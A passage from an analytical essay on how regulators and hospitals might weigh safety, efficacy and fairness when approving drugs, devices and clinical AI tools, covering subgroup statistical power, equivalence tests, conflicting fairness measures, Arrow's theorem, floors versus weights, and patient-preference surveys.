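When the difference between two groups is as large as a drug's average effect, the drug can be almost useless for the smaller group. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, but by 10 points less in the minority than in the majority, and the minority is 13 percent of participants. It would lower blood pressure by 11.3 points in the majority and 1.3 in the minority. The original trial of 1,000 people would have only about a 16 percent chance of detecting that difference.

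In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers it more reasonable to assume that the difference between groups is half the average effect, which gives the 16 in the title. Simulations in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) agree with the formula. Compared with detecting the average effect itself, a trial with two equal groups needed 4 times as many people to detect a difference of the same size, and at least 100 times as many to detect one less than a fifth as large.

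An AI model's miss rate is the share of sick patients that it fails to flag, so healthy patients add nothing to the estimate. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the sample size that matters in an audit is the number of sick patients in the smaller group, not the group's total size. They audited synthetic data for gaps along 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. How often a gap was significant correlated only moderately with its raw size (a rank correlation of 0.56) and more strongly with its size relative to the smallest gap the data could reliably reveal (0.78). Even a group of 500 patients can be too small. If 5 percent of them have the disease, the estimate rests on 25 people, and a measured miss rate of 20 percent could be off by about 16 points in either direction.

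Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. In a clinical AI study, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 75 percent of groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for an adequately powered test, compared with 31 percent of groups defined by two characteristics and none of those defined by three. An auditor could test for differences by sex or by race, but probably couldn't test whether results differ for older Black women.

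Some groups are too small for a fairness test to find significant evidence of bias, however lopsided the model's decisions are. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how lopsided the decisions must be to reach significance for a group of a given size. As a simple example, suppose a model rejects half of all applicants. It would reject all four members of a four-person group by chance 6.25 percent of the time (0.5⁴), so even that result misses the usual 5 percent cutoff.

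### False alarms

Testing many groups makes it more likely that an auditor will find a disparity where none exists. If a product works equally well for everyone and an auditor runs ten independent tests for disparity at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The FDA guidance gives about 22 percent for ten tests because it counts only false findings in a drug's favour, at 2.5 percent each.

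The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Testing each of the ten comparisons at 0.5 percent keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just under 5 percent. But a test that had 80 percent power before the correction would have only about 50 percent afterwards. An auditor who adds groups to be thorough can therefore be less likely to detect a real problem in any one group.

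False alarms are also common when researchers test a treatment separately in each group instead of testing the difference between groups directly. For example, they may find a significant effect in men but not in women and conclude that the treatment works better in men. Brookes and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment effect did not differ between groups. Separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7 to 66 percent of cases, depending on whether the treatment worked overall. A direct test of the difference did so in 5 percent, which is the expected rate.

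Even a direct test can mislead researchers who have looked at many groups. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* discusses a trial in which the drug clomethiazole seemed to help 545 patients with one severe type of stroke and, if anything, to harm the other 808. The review argues that nobody should have run a follow-on trial without being able to explain both results. A regulator who restricted a drug on evidence like this could deny it to people it would have helped.

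### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference, and data from a small study rarely do. The FDA guidance warns that failing to reject this assumption does not make it true, and *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* says such tests "might provide a false sense of consistency" across groups. A developer who only has to avoid a significant difference has a reason to enrol as few people as possible from each minority.

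An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The decision-maker sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference. The test assumes that the difference is at least that large, and the developer has to provide evidence that it is smaller. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for regulatory audits. At the 5 percent level, a model passes only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

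Suppose the margin for a sepsis alert is a 5-point difference in miss rates between two groups. The two kinds of test can give opposite answers:

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients in each group | 100 | 10,000 |
| Miss rates | 20% and 24% | 20% and 22% |
| 90% interval for the difference | −5.6 to 13.6 points | 1.1 to 2.9 points |
| Significance test | No difference found: pass | Difference found: fail |
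| Equivalence test | Could exceed 5 points: fail | Within 5 points: pass |

The equivalence test gives the more sensible answer in both studies. The first tool might miss many more patients in one group than in another, and the second almost certainly has only a small gap between groups.

This test needs a lot of data, however. If both groups truly have a miss rate of 20 percent, the developer needs about 1,100 sepsis patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing. If 5 percent of patients have sepsis, that means about 22,000 patients per group. Halving the margin would quadruple these numbers. A strict margin could therefore keep a fair tool from reaching anyone. Someone also has to justify the margin, just as the FDA would have to justify the limits in its draft on pulse oximeters.

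### Ways to learn more about small groups

Enrolling more people from a small group is the most direct remedy. Raising its share of the participants from 13 to 35 percent cuts the multiplier 1/(p(1 − p)) from 8.8 to 4.4. An enrolment goal that only matches the group's 13 percent share of patients leaves the multiplier at 8.8. In simulations by Reichmann and colleagues, trials that fixed the number of participants from each group in advance kept their planned 80 percent power. Trials that recruited freely lost power when the smaller group turned out even smaller than planned. Fixing the numbers means turning volunteers away, and the trial's overall average may no longer represent patients in general.

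A trial that enrols enough patients from different groups can show that the groups respond differently to a drug, but not why. ALLHAT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, had more than 40,000 participants, 35 percent of them African American, according to *Timeline of History of Hypertension Treatment*. It was large enough to find that lisinopril, one of the drugs, did worse in Black patients on several measures, including strokes. American guidelines then recommended different first treatments by race. *The Self-Fulfilling Process of Clinical Race Correction* criticises that step, noting that the racial findings came from the trial's secondary outcomes.

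Another remedy is to approve a product and require more data afterwards. The FDA did this for diabetes drugs in 2008, out of concern that some might damage the heart. Companies had to show before approval that any increase in cardiovascular risk from a new drug was less than 80 percent, and eventually that it was less than 30 percent. The agency approved liraglutide in 2010 and required its maker, Novo Nordisk, to run a large trial called LEADER. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* (Nielsen, DeChiaro and Goldman, 2021) describes the results from 9,340 participants in 32 countries. By 2016 the trial had found that liraglutide lowered the risk by about 13 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 22 percent.

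The staged approach worked well for the average patient, but it took six years and did not settle whether the drug worked equally well everywhere. The risk ratio compared with placebo was 0.62 in Asia and 1.01 in North America, where there was no apparent benefit. The planned test found no clear evidence that the regions differed (p = 0.20). A later comparison of American participants with everyone else was barely significant, and it was not corrected for the number of comparisons. Americans had also taken the drug less consistently, which might explain their result.

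Sometimes a later study covers people whom the original trials left out. The FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence* lists a required study that uses a patient registry to examine pregnancies and newborns among women taking Elelyso. Registry data are much better than none, but a registry does not assign treatment at random, so the women taking the drug may differ from others in ways that affect the results.

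The third remedy is to pool information across groups with a hierarchical model. The model estimates the effect in each group as a weighted average:

pooled estimate = B × (group's own result) + (1 − B) × (overall result)

In a simple version, B = τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects between groups and s² is the statistical uncertainty in the group's own result. A small group has a large s², so its estimate moves further towards the overall result.

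FDA statisticians applied a model of this kind to LEADER. The estimate for Asia, which had only 711 participants, moved from 0.62 to 0.80, and the estimate for North America from 1.01 to 0.94. Nielsen and colleagues, who work for Novo Nordisk, conclude that the overall benefit applies in every region. The FDA supports the general method in its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which uses LEADER as an example.

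Pooling is a good way to avoid overreacting to a chance result. But it assumes that the groups are related, which is what a justice test is supposed to check. If a drug truly fails one small group, pooling will make the failure look milder.

Best, Price and colleagues (2021) make that assumption explicit in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*. They work for GSK, which funded the trial they analyse. The trial tested the asthma drug mepolizumab in 551 adults and 25 adolescents. The drug halved the rate of asthma attacks overall. Among the adolescents alone, the estimated reduction was 33 percent, but the interval ran from an 83 percent reduction to a rate more than two and a half times as high. Their model starts with a weight, between 0 and 1, for the belief that the adult results apply to adolescents, then adjusts it according to how well the adolescent data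 fit the adult results.

They call the starting weight a "subjective judgement" and recommend finding the lowest weight at which the drug would pass. Their published formulas and data give a weight of about 0.7 if passing requires a 97.5 percent probability that the drug helps adolescents. With a starting weight of 0.5, the probability is only about 95 percent. Biology gives a fairly strong reason to expect the drug to work similarly at both ages, which supports a high weight. It doesn't show that 0.7 is better than 0.6, so the weight could still be arbitrary for this decision. The advantage of the method is that critics can see exactly which assumption to dispute.

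### Measures of fairness that conflict

More data cannot resolve a conflict between two definitions of fairness. Suppose a test flags patients who may have a disease. Its predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and its false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. It seems fair for the predictive value, false-positive rate and miss rate each to be the same in every group.

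Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that one equation links them:

false-positive rate = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − miss rate)

In this equation, p is the prevalence of the disease in the group and PPV is the predictive value. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each:

| | Prevalence 0.5 | Prevalence 0.2 |
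|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Sick people flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Healthy people flagged | 150 | 60 |
| All healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the test finds the same share of sick people in each. But a healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Developers could equalize the false-positive rates by raising the second group's to 30 percent while leaving its miss rate unchanged, but the test would then flag 240 healthy people in that group instead of 60. This would lower the group's predictive value to 37 percent without helping anyone in the first group.

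Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. The equation implies that if COMPAS had equal predictive values and equal miss rates for both groups, its false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

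In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found a similar conflict among three conditions for risk scores. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the disease. The other two are that sick people have the same average score in every group, and that healthy people do too.

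A short calculation shows why these goals conflict. Call the average score *y* for sick people and *x* for healthy people. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its prevalence, so p*y* + (1 − p)*x* = p. Rearranging gives

*x* = (p/(1 − p)) × (1 − *y*)

With a prevalence of 0.5, *x* must equal 1 − *y*, and with a prevalence of 0.2, it must equal a quarter of 1 − *y*. Both equations can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. The groups can also have the same *x* and *y* if their prevalence is the same. When prevalence differs, Chouldechova's equation also allows a yes-or-no test with no false positives to have the same predictive value and error rates in both groups, even if it misses some sick people.

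Few tools are perfect, and prevalence often differs between groups, so someone has to choose which measure to equalise. Equal false-positive rates are a popular choice, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives reasons to be careful. Making predictions worse for one group can sometimes lower its false-positive rate. The rate can also fall because the mix of people tested has changed. If doctors tested another 500 healthy people from the first group above and all tested negative, the false-positive rate would drop from 30 to 15 percent, although the same 150 people would still get false alarms.

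It is more sensible to choose the measure by the harm each error does. Roy and colleagues do this for several hospital tools. For a sepsis alert, they give priority to the miss rate at a fixed rate of alarms, because delayed treatment can quickly be fatal. A false alarm is usually less serious, though it wastes staff time and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. For a tool that predicts death in hospital, a false positive is more worrying, since it could lead doctors to discuss ending treatment with the family of someone who would have survived. These are reasons to prefer one measure over another, but they do not produce exact weights.

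### What to settle before the data arrive

If a developer can choose the groups, the measure or the margin after seeing the results, almost any product can be made to look fair. The FDA guidance already tells drug companies to specify their endpoints and analyses in advance, and not to change the plan once they know who received which treatment. A body that adds a justice criterion to a gate should settle at least the following:

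- which groups it will compare, and the smallest number of people it needs from each
- which measure of fairness it will use, and what harm makes that measure the right one
- the largest acceptable difference, and whether the developer has to prove that the true difference is smaller
- how it will correct for testing several groups, and how much power each test must have
- whether it will pool data across groups, and with what starting assumptions
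- what it will do if the result is inconclusive

A fair tool is more likely to fail a fairness test when one group is small. Suppose a hospital tests its sepsis alert on 300 sepsis patients from a minority and 2,700 others, and the alert's true miss rate is 20 percent in both groups. If the test must show that the two rates differ by less than 5 percentage points, the alert has only about a 32 percent chance of passing. With a margin of 8 points, it has a 90 percent chance.

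The hospital should not choose 8 points just because the tool would then pass. If 5 points is the most that doctors can justify, the hospital could use the tool for a limited period while it collects more data, and set a date to decide again. It could also wait, if its current way of detecting sepsis is good enough. Either choice is reasonable, but the hospital should make it before anyone knows which result would suit the developer.

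## What formal theory says about combining criteria

A hospital that fixes its groups, margins and tests in advance gets a clear result on each criterion but still has to combine the results into one decision. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied this kind of problem for elections, where the task is to combine voters' rankings of the candidates. Some of their theorems still hold when criteria replace voters.

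### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a hospital is comparing three sepsis alerts, A, B and C. From best to worst, the alerts rank A, B, C on safety, B, C, A on efficacy, and C, A, B on justice. A natural rule is to prefer whichever alert is better on more criteria. A then beats B on safety and justice, B beats C on safety and efficacy, and C beats A on efficacy and justice. Each alert loses to another, so the rule can't pick a winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle among voters in 1785.

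In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the five conditions he imposed. With criteria in place of voters, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering:** the result is always an overall ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
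- **Weak Pareto:** a product that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two products depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- **Nondictatorship:** no criterion settles every comparison in which it favours one product.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options.

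A priority rule that puts safety first violates only the last condition, because safety is then a "dictator" in Arrow's sense, even if efficacy and justice break ties. Awarding points for each place in the rankings violates independence. Of the three products from the start, X scored 9, 9 and 4 on safety, efficacy and justice, Y scored 7, 7 and 7, and Z scored 10, 5 and 8. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X gets 6 points and Y gets 5. If Z's justice score fell from 8 to 6, Y would rank first on justice and tie with X at 6 points, although nothing about X or Y had changed.

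Relaxing the ordering condition doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must still be consistent with each other but ties need not be, then each criterion in some group has a veto. The rule ranks one product above another whenever every criterion in the group favours it, and never when any of them favours the other. If all three criteria have a veto, X, Y and Z tie, because none of them is better than another on every criterion.

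A gate usually deals with one product at a time. When there are only two options, such as approve and refuse, many rules meet Arrow's conditions. But regulators can often choose a third option, approval with restrictions. They also want to treat similar products alike, which means comparing many products over the years.

### From voters to criteria

Arrow applied his framework to criteria in a 1986 book on industrial decisions, written with Hervé Raynaud. Okasha (2011) applied it to science in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. The historian Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists share criteria such as accuracy and simplicity but can reasonably weigh them differently, so there are many acceptable rules for choosing a theory. If Arrow's theorem applies, however, there is no acceptable rule.

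Unrestricted domain is the most doubtful condition here. The philosopher Michael Morreau objected that a rule for choosing theories doesn't need to handle every ranking, since some rankings can't occur. A voter could have preferred a different candidate, but a theory that is more complicated than another could hardly have been simpler. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted much of this but replied that Arrow's result can still hold when fewer rankings are possible. Morreau himself has stated a version of the theorem that requires only a "rich" variety of rankings.

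Okasha also reports a partial result by the economist John Weymark. If there are two criteria, one of which has a fixed ranking, and neither allows ties, some rule meets Arrow's other conditions. However, under such a rule, any three options include at least one pair that a single criterion decides alone. This is better than a dictatorship, but still awkward for a rule meant to balance two criteria.

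The objection is weaker for products than for theories. A drug's place in a safety ranking depends on trial results, and a regulator who writes a rule before the trials has to prepare for nearly any combination of results. The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out that a moral value's ranking of a given option is fixed, unlike a voter's. Even so, a regulator without the facts doesn't yet know how a fixed standard of justice will rank the products.

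A similar problem can arise within one criterion. In *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, Stegenga (2011) proved a version of Arrow's theorem for combining different kinds of evidence about the same hypotheses. A regulator judging a drug's safety, for instance, may have conflicting results from a trial, a patient registry and laboratory studies. Stegenga accepts that even the Pareto condition has exceptions when combining evidence. For example, two doctors might each report giving the same patient a drug that helps. Each report alone is good news, but the two drugs together could be fatal.

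Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that combining evidence differs in relevant ways from combining votes. This seems right for most regulatory evidence. A regulator can give a large randomised trial more weight than a small registry because the trial is more reliable, whereas an election normally counts every voter equally. But a regulator can't use reliability to decide how much weight safety should get against justice, because those are separate goals, not sources of evidence about the same fact.

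### Comparing gains on different criteria

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, which can show that one product is fairer than another but not by how much. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring each criterion on a numerical scale is not enough to avoid the impossibility. In general, gains on different scales must also be comparable.

Once it can do that, many rules meet Arrow's conditions. One is to add the scores, which ranks Z first and Y last. Another is to rank products by their lowest score, which puts Y first and X last. But anyone who adds a 9 for safety to a 4 for justice assumes that a point is worth the same on both scales, which is a choice about how to weight them. Okasha concludes that avoiding Arrow's problem in this way brings back Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose among them.

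A rule that multiplies scores instead of adding them is an apparent exception, provided every scale has a true zero and no negative scores. Changing the units of one scale then multiplies every product's overall score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The rule gives X 324, Y 343 and Z 400 without anyone having to decide how many injuries equal one point of unfairness.

However, multiplying lets a small percentage gain on one criterion offset roughly the same percentage loss on another. A regulator who thought efficacy should count for more could square its score before multiplying. The totals would then be 2,916 for X, 2,401 for Y and 2,000 for Z, reversing their order. The powers act as weights, so the regulator is still choosing weights, only less obviously.

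Sometimes a wider theory justifies one formula. Probability theory, for example, gives Bayesian statisticians good reasons to multiply the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. No comparable theory exists for combining safety with justice.

Using grades is another way around Arrow's impossibility result. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* and Boyer Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026) both propose grades for choosing between scientific theories. Ranking products by their middle grade meets a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. Suppose a score of 9 or more is excellent, 7 to 8 is good, 5 to 6 is acceptable and anything lower is poor. X has two excellents and a poor, so its middle grade is excellent and it comes first. Y and Z tie with a middle grade of good.

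X wins despite its poor grade on justice, which is a strange result for a gate. The method also requires "good" to mean the same on every criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if graders may have very different standards for awarding the same grade, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again. Deciding that a "good" for justice matches a "good" for safety is less precise than setting a numerical weight, but it is the same kind of judgement.

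### What a weight means

In the 1970s Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out what became the standard theory of weighted rules. In their theory, as in the British guidance, a weight measures how much it matters to go from a criterion's worst level to its best, so changing either level can reverse a decision.

Suppose a regulator gives equal weight to serious injuries and to the gap in miss rates between two groups, and the gap can be anywhere from 0 to 10 points:

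- If the injury scale runs from 0 to 100 per 10,000 patients, closing the gap by 1 point is worth 10 injuries.
- If the injury scale runs from 0 to 50 per 10,000 patients, closing the gap by 1 point is worth 5 injuries.

Suppose a redesign would close the gap by 1 point but cause 7 more injuries per 10,000 patients. With equal weights, the regulator would accept it on the longer injury scale and reject it on the shorter one.

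Nobody can therefore assess a statement such as "safety counts for half the total" without knowing the scales. A regulator can avoid the problem by stating the exchange rate directly, for example that 1 point of the gap is worth 7 injuries per 10,000 patients. Officials might be uncomfortable publishing this, but others could then understand the weight and argue about it.

### Why floors do not avoid weights

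A floor rule sets a minimum score for each criterion, which avoids adding or multiplying scores but ignores any improvement above the minimum. If the floor is 6 on each criterion, a product that scores 10 on safety, 10 on efficacy and 5.9 on justice fails, while one that scores 6 on everything passes. Hardly anyone values fairness so that a small increase matters more than any gain in safety or efficacy at 5.9 but doesn't matter at all at 6.1.

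Setting a floor on one criterion still trades it off against the others. Suppose a hospital refuses any sepsis alert whose miss rates differ by more than 5 percentage points between groups. It turns down an alert that would save 40 lives a year with a gap of 5.5 points, and buys one that would save 10 lives a year with a gap of 4.5. The hospital may have good reasons, but it has given up 30 lives a year to narrow the gap by 1 point.

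There are still good arguments for floors, including one from rights. Researchers may not enrol competent adults in a drug trial without their consent, however many patients the drug might cure, and anyone who asks how many cures would make up for the lack of consent misunderstands what consent is for. A floor expresses this better than a very large weight, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite weight. But rights can justify having a floor without determining where to set it. For example, the FDA can't work out from a right to equal treatment whether to limit an oximeter's unequal error to 1.5 points or 1 point.

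Permanent harm can justify giving safety more weight, and it is also a reason to set a safety floor. When a mistake would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm, it makes sense to refuse a product until the evidence is better. This argument is strong for a cosmetic implant but much weaker for the only treatment for a fatal disease, because patients may die while they wait.

Ease of enforcement is probably the most widely useful argument for floors. An inspector can check a floor without knowing anything about the other criteria. Under a weighted rule, a company with a dangerous product has a reason to submit optimistic estimates of its benefits until its total score passes, and a safety floor prevents this. So even someone who thinks that every criterion can be traded against every other might prefer floors in practice. They would still need to work out how much benefit would be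 lost at each possible floor before setting one.

### Three reviewers and one product

Several people usually judge a product together, and combining their opinions can go wrong even if they all use the same floors. Suppose three reviewers agree that a product must be safe enough, effective enough and fair enough:

| | Safe enough? | Effective enough? | Fair enough? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
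| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel finds by two votes to one that the product meets each criterion, and then unanimously votes against approving it. The panel's votes are inconsistent even though each reviewer's votes are consistent. The panel on the Maestro implant had a similar problem when most members voted that it was not effective and most also voted that its benefits outweighed its risks.

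Legal scholars had noticed the same paradox in courts with several judges. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends beyond majority voting. When the questions are linked as they are here, no rule that treats all members equally and all questions alike can turn every set of consistent individual judgements into complete and consistent group judgements.

In practice, a panel usually gives up treating all questions alike. It can vote on each criterion and approve the product if all three votes succeed, or it can vote only on approval. Voting on the criteria gives the company reasons that it can examine and appeal against. One objection is that the panel in the table would then approve a product that every member wants to refuse. A defender can reply that each criterion had majority support, and that each reviewer was outvoted on the criterion that led them to vote no.

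The two procedures also make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer judges each criterion correctly 80 percent of the time, and all these judgments are independent. If a product is good enough on all three criteria, a panel that votes on each criterion will approve it 72 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a panel that votes only on approval. If the product falls short on one criterion, the first panel will wrongly approve it about 8 percent of the time and the second about 4.5 percent. The choice of procedure therefore depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. Voting on the criteria is better if refusing a good product is nearly as bad as approving a bad one, and voting only on approval is better if approving a bad one is much worse.

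### Products that are neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose a reviewer knows all the facts about X and Y but can't say which is better, because X is safer and more effective while Y is much fairer. To test whether they are equally good, she can compare Y with a slightly better version of X, for example one with a safety score of 9.1 instead of 9. If X and Y were equal, the improved X would be better than Y. If she still can't say which is better, X and Y probably weren't equal.

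Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Joseph Raz held that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so in borderline cases there is no definite answer about whether one option is better. On all three views, there may be no exact weight for a regulator to discover, however much research it does.

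A person choosing between two careers in this position can pick one and commit to it, but a public body owes the company and the patients a reason. It can still rely on a rule about who has to prove what. When the benefits are neither greater nor smaller than the risks, the regulator rejects the product if the applicant must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and approves it if the regulator must show that the product is unacceptable. Legislators can choose between these rules in advance and defend the choice on general grounds, such as how often companies exaggerate.

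Precedent matters too. Without it, a regulator could approve X one year and refuse a slightly safer version of X the next, saying both times that the case was too close to settle by reasoning. Each decision might be defensible alone, but together they would approve the worse product and refuse the better one.

A reviewer who calls two products incomparable may only lack the evidence to tell which is better. This will often be true of new drugs and AI models, so a body should first ask whether any obtainable fact would settle the question. If one would, and the decision can wait, the body should get that fact rather than use incomparability as an excuse for not investigating.

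### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Before anyone can weigh justice against safety and efficacy, they have to decide what a just distribution is. Equality requires groups to do equally well. Priority gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Sufficiency requires everyone to have enough. Suppose a hospital can choose between three versions of a sepsis alert and sees 1,000 sepsis patients a year, 100 of them from a minority:

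| Version | Missed in the majority (of 900) | Missed in the minority (of 100) | Gap in miss rates | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 10 points | 110 |
| B | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) | None | 200 |
| C | 99 (11%) | 15 (15%) | 4 points | 114 |

A rule based only on equality chooses B. But B misses 90 more majority patients than A and doesn't help anyone in the minority. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection: if equality is valuable in itself, then making some people worse off is an improvement in one respect even when nobody gains.

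*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) found that many methods for making algorithms fair level down in this way. It says the field has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default" by defining fairness as a smaller gap between groups. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* raises the same objection to requiring equal rates of positive decisions, equal accuracy or an equal mix of errors. Thomsen holds that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad when and because it causes harm, which much better explains what is wrong with B.

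Egalitarians can fairly reply that equality is only one value among several, so B can be better than A in one respect and much worse overall. This is consistent, but it requires them to say how many more missed patients they would accept for the sake of equality. They can also argue that unequal treatment does further damage, such as stigma, that miss rates don't capture. That may be true, but then someone should measure the damage. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers on fair algorithms do not do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down.

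A gate can level down by refusing a product. Suppose that without any alert, staff miss 30 percent of sepsis patients in both groups. Refusing A because of its 10-point gap would keep the miss rates equal, but staff would miss 190 more patients a year than with A, 10 of them in the minority. The best defence of the refusal is that it might push the developer to produce C. If C arrived a year later, staff would have missed 10 more minority patients in that year than with A, and would miss 5 fewer in each year afterwards, so it would take two years of using C to make up for the delay. Approving A with a deadline for improving it would usually be better.

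Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for every group instead of equal results. If the hospital rejected any version that missed more than 15 percent of sepsis patients in any group, only C would pass. This is a sufficiency rule, and like other such rules it allows inequality between groups that all meet the minimum. With a limit of 20 percent, all three versions would pass, including A, which misses minority patients at twice the majority's rate.

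*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule requiring an equal share of each group to have enough can still allow levelling down. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another get treatment in time, cutting both to 70 percent would satisfy the rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline that no group may fall below. The baseline rules out levelling down, but if it is set at each group's result under A, it also rules out C, because C misses 9 more majority patients than A does.

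*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) examines cases in which an organisation can select only a limited number of people, so helping one group can mean taking something from another. For example, a clinic with 20 free appointments can't give more of them to minority patients without giving fewer to other patients. A limit on each group's harm is then useful only if the clinic has enough appointments to keep all groups within it.

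Priority avoids levelling down because it never counts a loss as a gain. Its strictest form selects the option that is best for the worst-off group, which is C. But it would still select C if C missed 134 majority patients instead of 99, which is 44 more than A misses, to catch 5 more minority patients. A moderate version counts each missed minority patient as *w* missed majority patients. C is then better than A if 99 + 15*w* < 90 + 20*w*, which means *w* > 1.8.

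The hospital would need a reason to give minority patients more weight, since a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous in either group. It might point out that minority patients live further from a hospital, or arrive sicker, and so are less likely to recover from a late diagnosis. These are good reasons for setting *w* above 1, but they don't show whether it should be 1.5 or 2, and the choice between A and C depends on that.

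## Experiments and surveys that try to measure the weights

A hospital that can't decide how much weight to give a missed minority patient could survey people. Economists have methods for measuring how much risk people would accept for a benefit, and how much total health they would give up to reduce inequality. If people's answers agreed closely, a regulator would have a reason to choose one weight over another.

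### From choices to a rate of exchange

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe two products by a few features and ask each respondent to choose one. They repeat this with different combinations of features, then use the choices to estimate how much of one feature people would give up for another.

A simplified model for a weight-loss device might give each device this score, with invented numbers:

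score = 0.1 × (percent of body weight lost) − 0.4 × (deaths per 10,000 patients)

Suppose a device's score rises by 0.1 for each percent of body weight that patients lose and falls by 0.4 for each death per 10,000 patients. Device A takes off 20 percent and kills 3 in 10,000, so it scores 0.8. Device B takes off 10 percent and kills 1 in 10,000, so it scores 0.6. The usual model sets the chance that someone picks A at 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), which is 55 percent here. In a real study, researchers start with people's choices and look for the weights, here 0.1 and 0.4, that make those choices most likely.

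With these numbers, 1 more death per 10,000 cancels out 4 percentage points of weight loss. The maximum acceptable risk, at which the harm cancels the benefit, is 5 deaths per 10,000 for a 20 percent weight loss (0.1 × 20 / 0.4). If needing an operation lowered the score by 1, the maximum acceptable risk would fall to 2.5 deaths per 10,000.

Researchers can then apply the measured weights to trial results, as *Patient-Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments* did for epilepsy drugs. Patients helped choose the outcomes that mattered most and then completed a choice experiment. The researchers combined the patients' weights with data from a clinical trial to compare the drugs. Together, these steps form a complete weighted rule for safety and efficacy.

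### The obesity device survey

The FDA sponsored a study of this kind to inform its own decisions. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 540 American adults with obesity about imaginary weight-loss devices. The devices differed in how much weight people lost and for how long, and in their effect on related illnesses. They also differed in the risks of death, side effects and hospital stays, the type of operation, and the limits on diet. An earlier presentation of the survey, *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2013), reported that the answers passed tests of quality, including whether respondents reacted to the size of a risk.

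The researchers turned the results into a calculator for the FDA. In their example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01 percent chance of death in exchange for losing about 10 percent of body weight for five years. At that risk, about one in 10,000 patients with the device would die. More cautious patients would need to lose more weight to accept the same risk.

Ho and colleagues saw this variation as a reason to approve effective devices for risk-tolerant patients. This is sensible when the person who gets the benefit also bears the risk, because a cautious patient can refuse the device. The same reasoning would not work for an AI model that could help someone build a weapon, since the possible victims include people who never chose to use the model.

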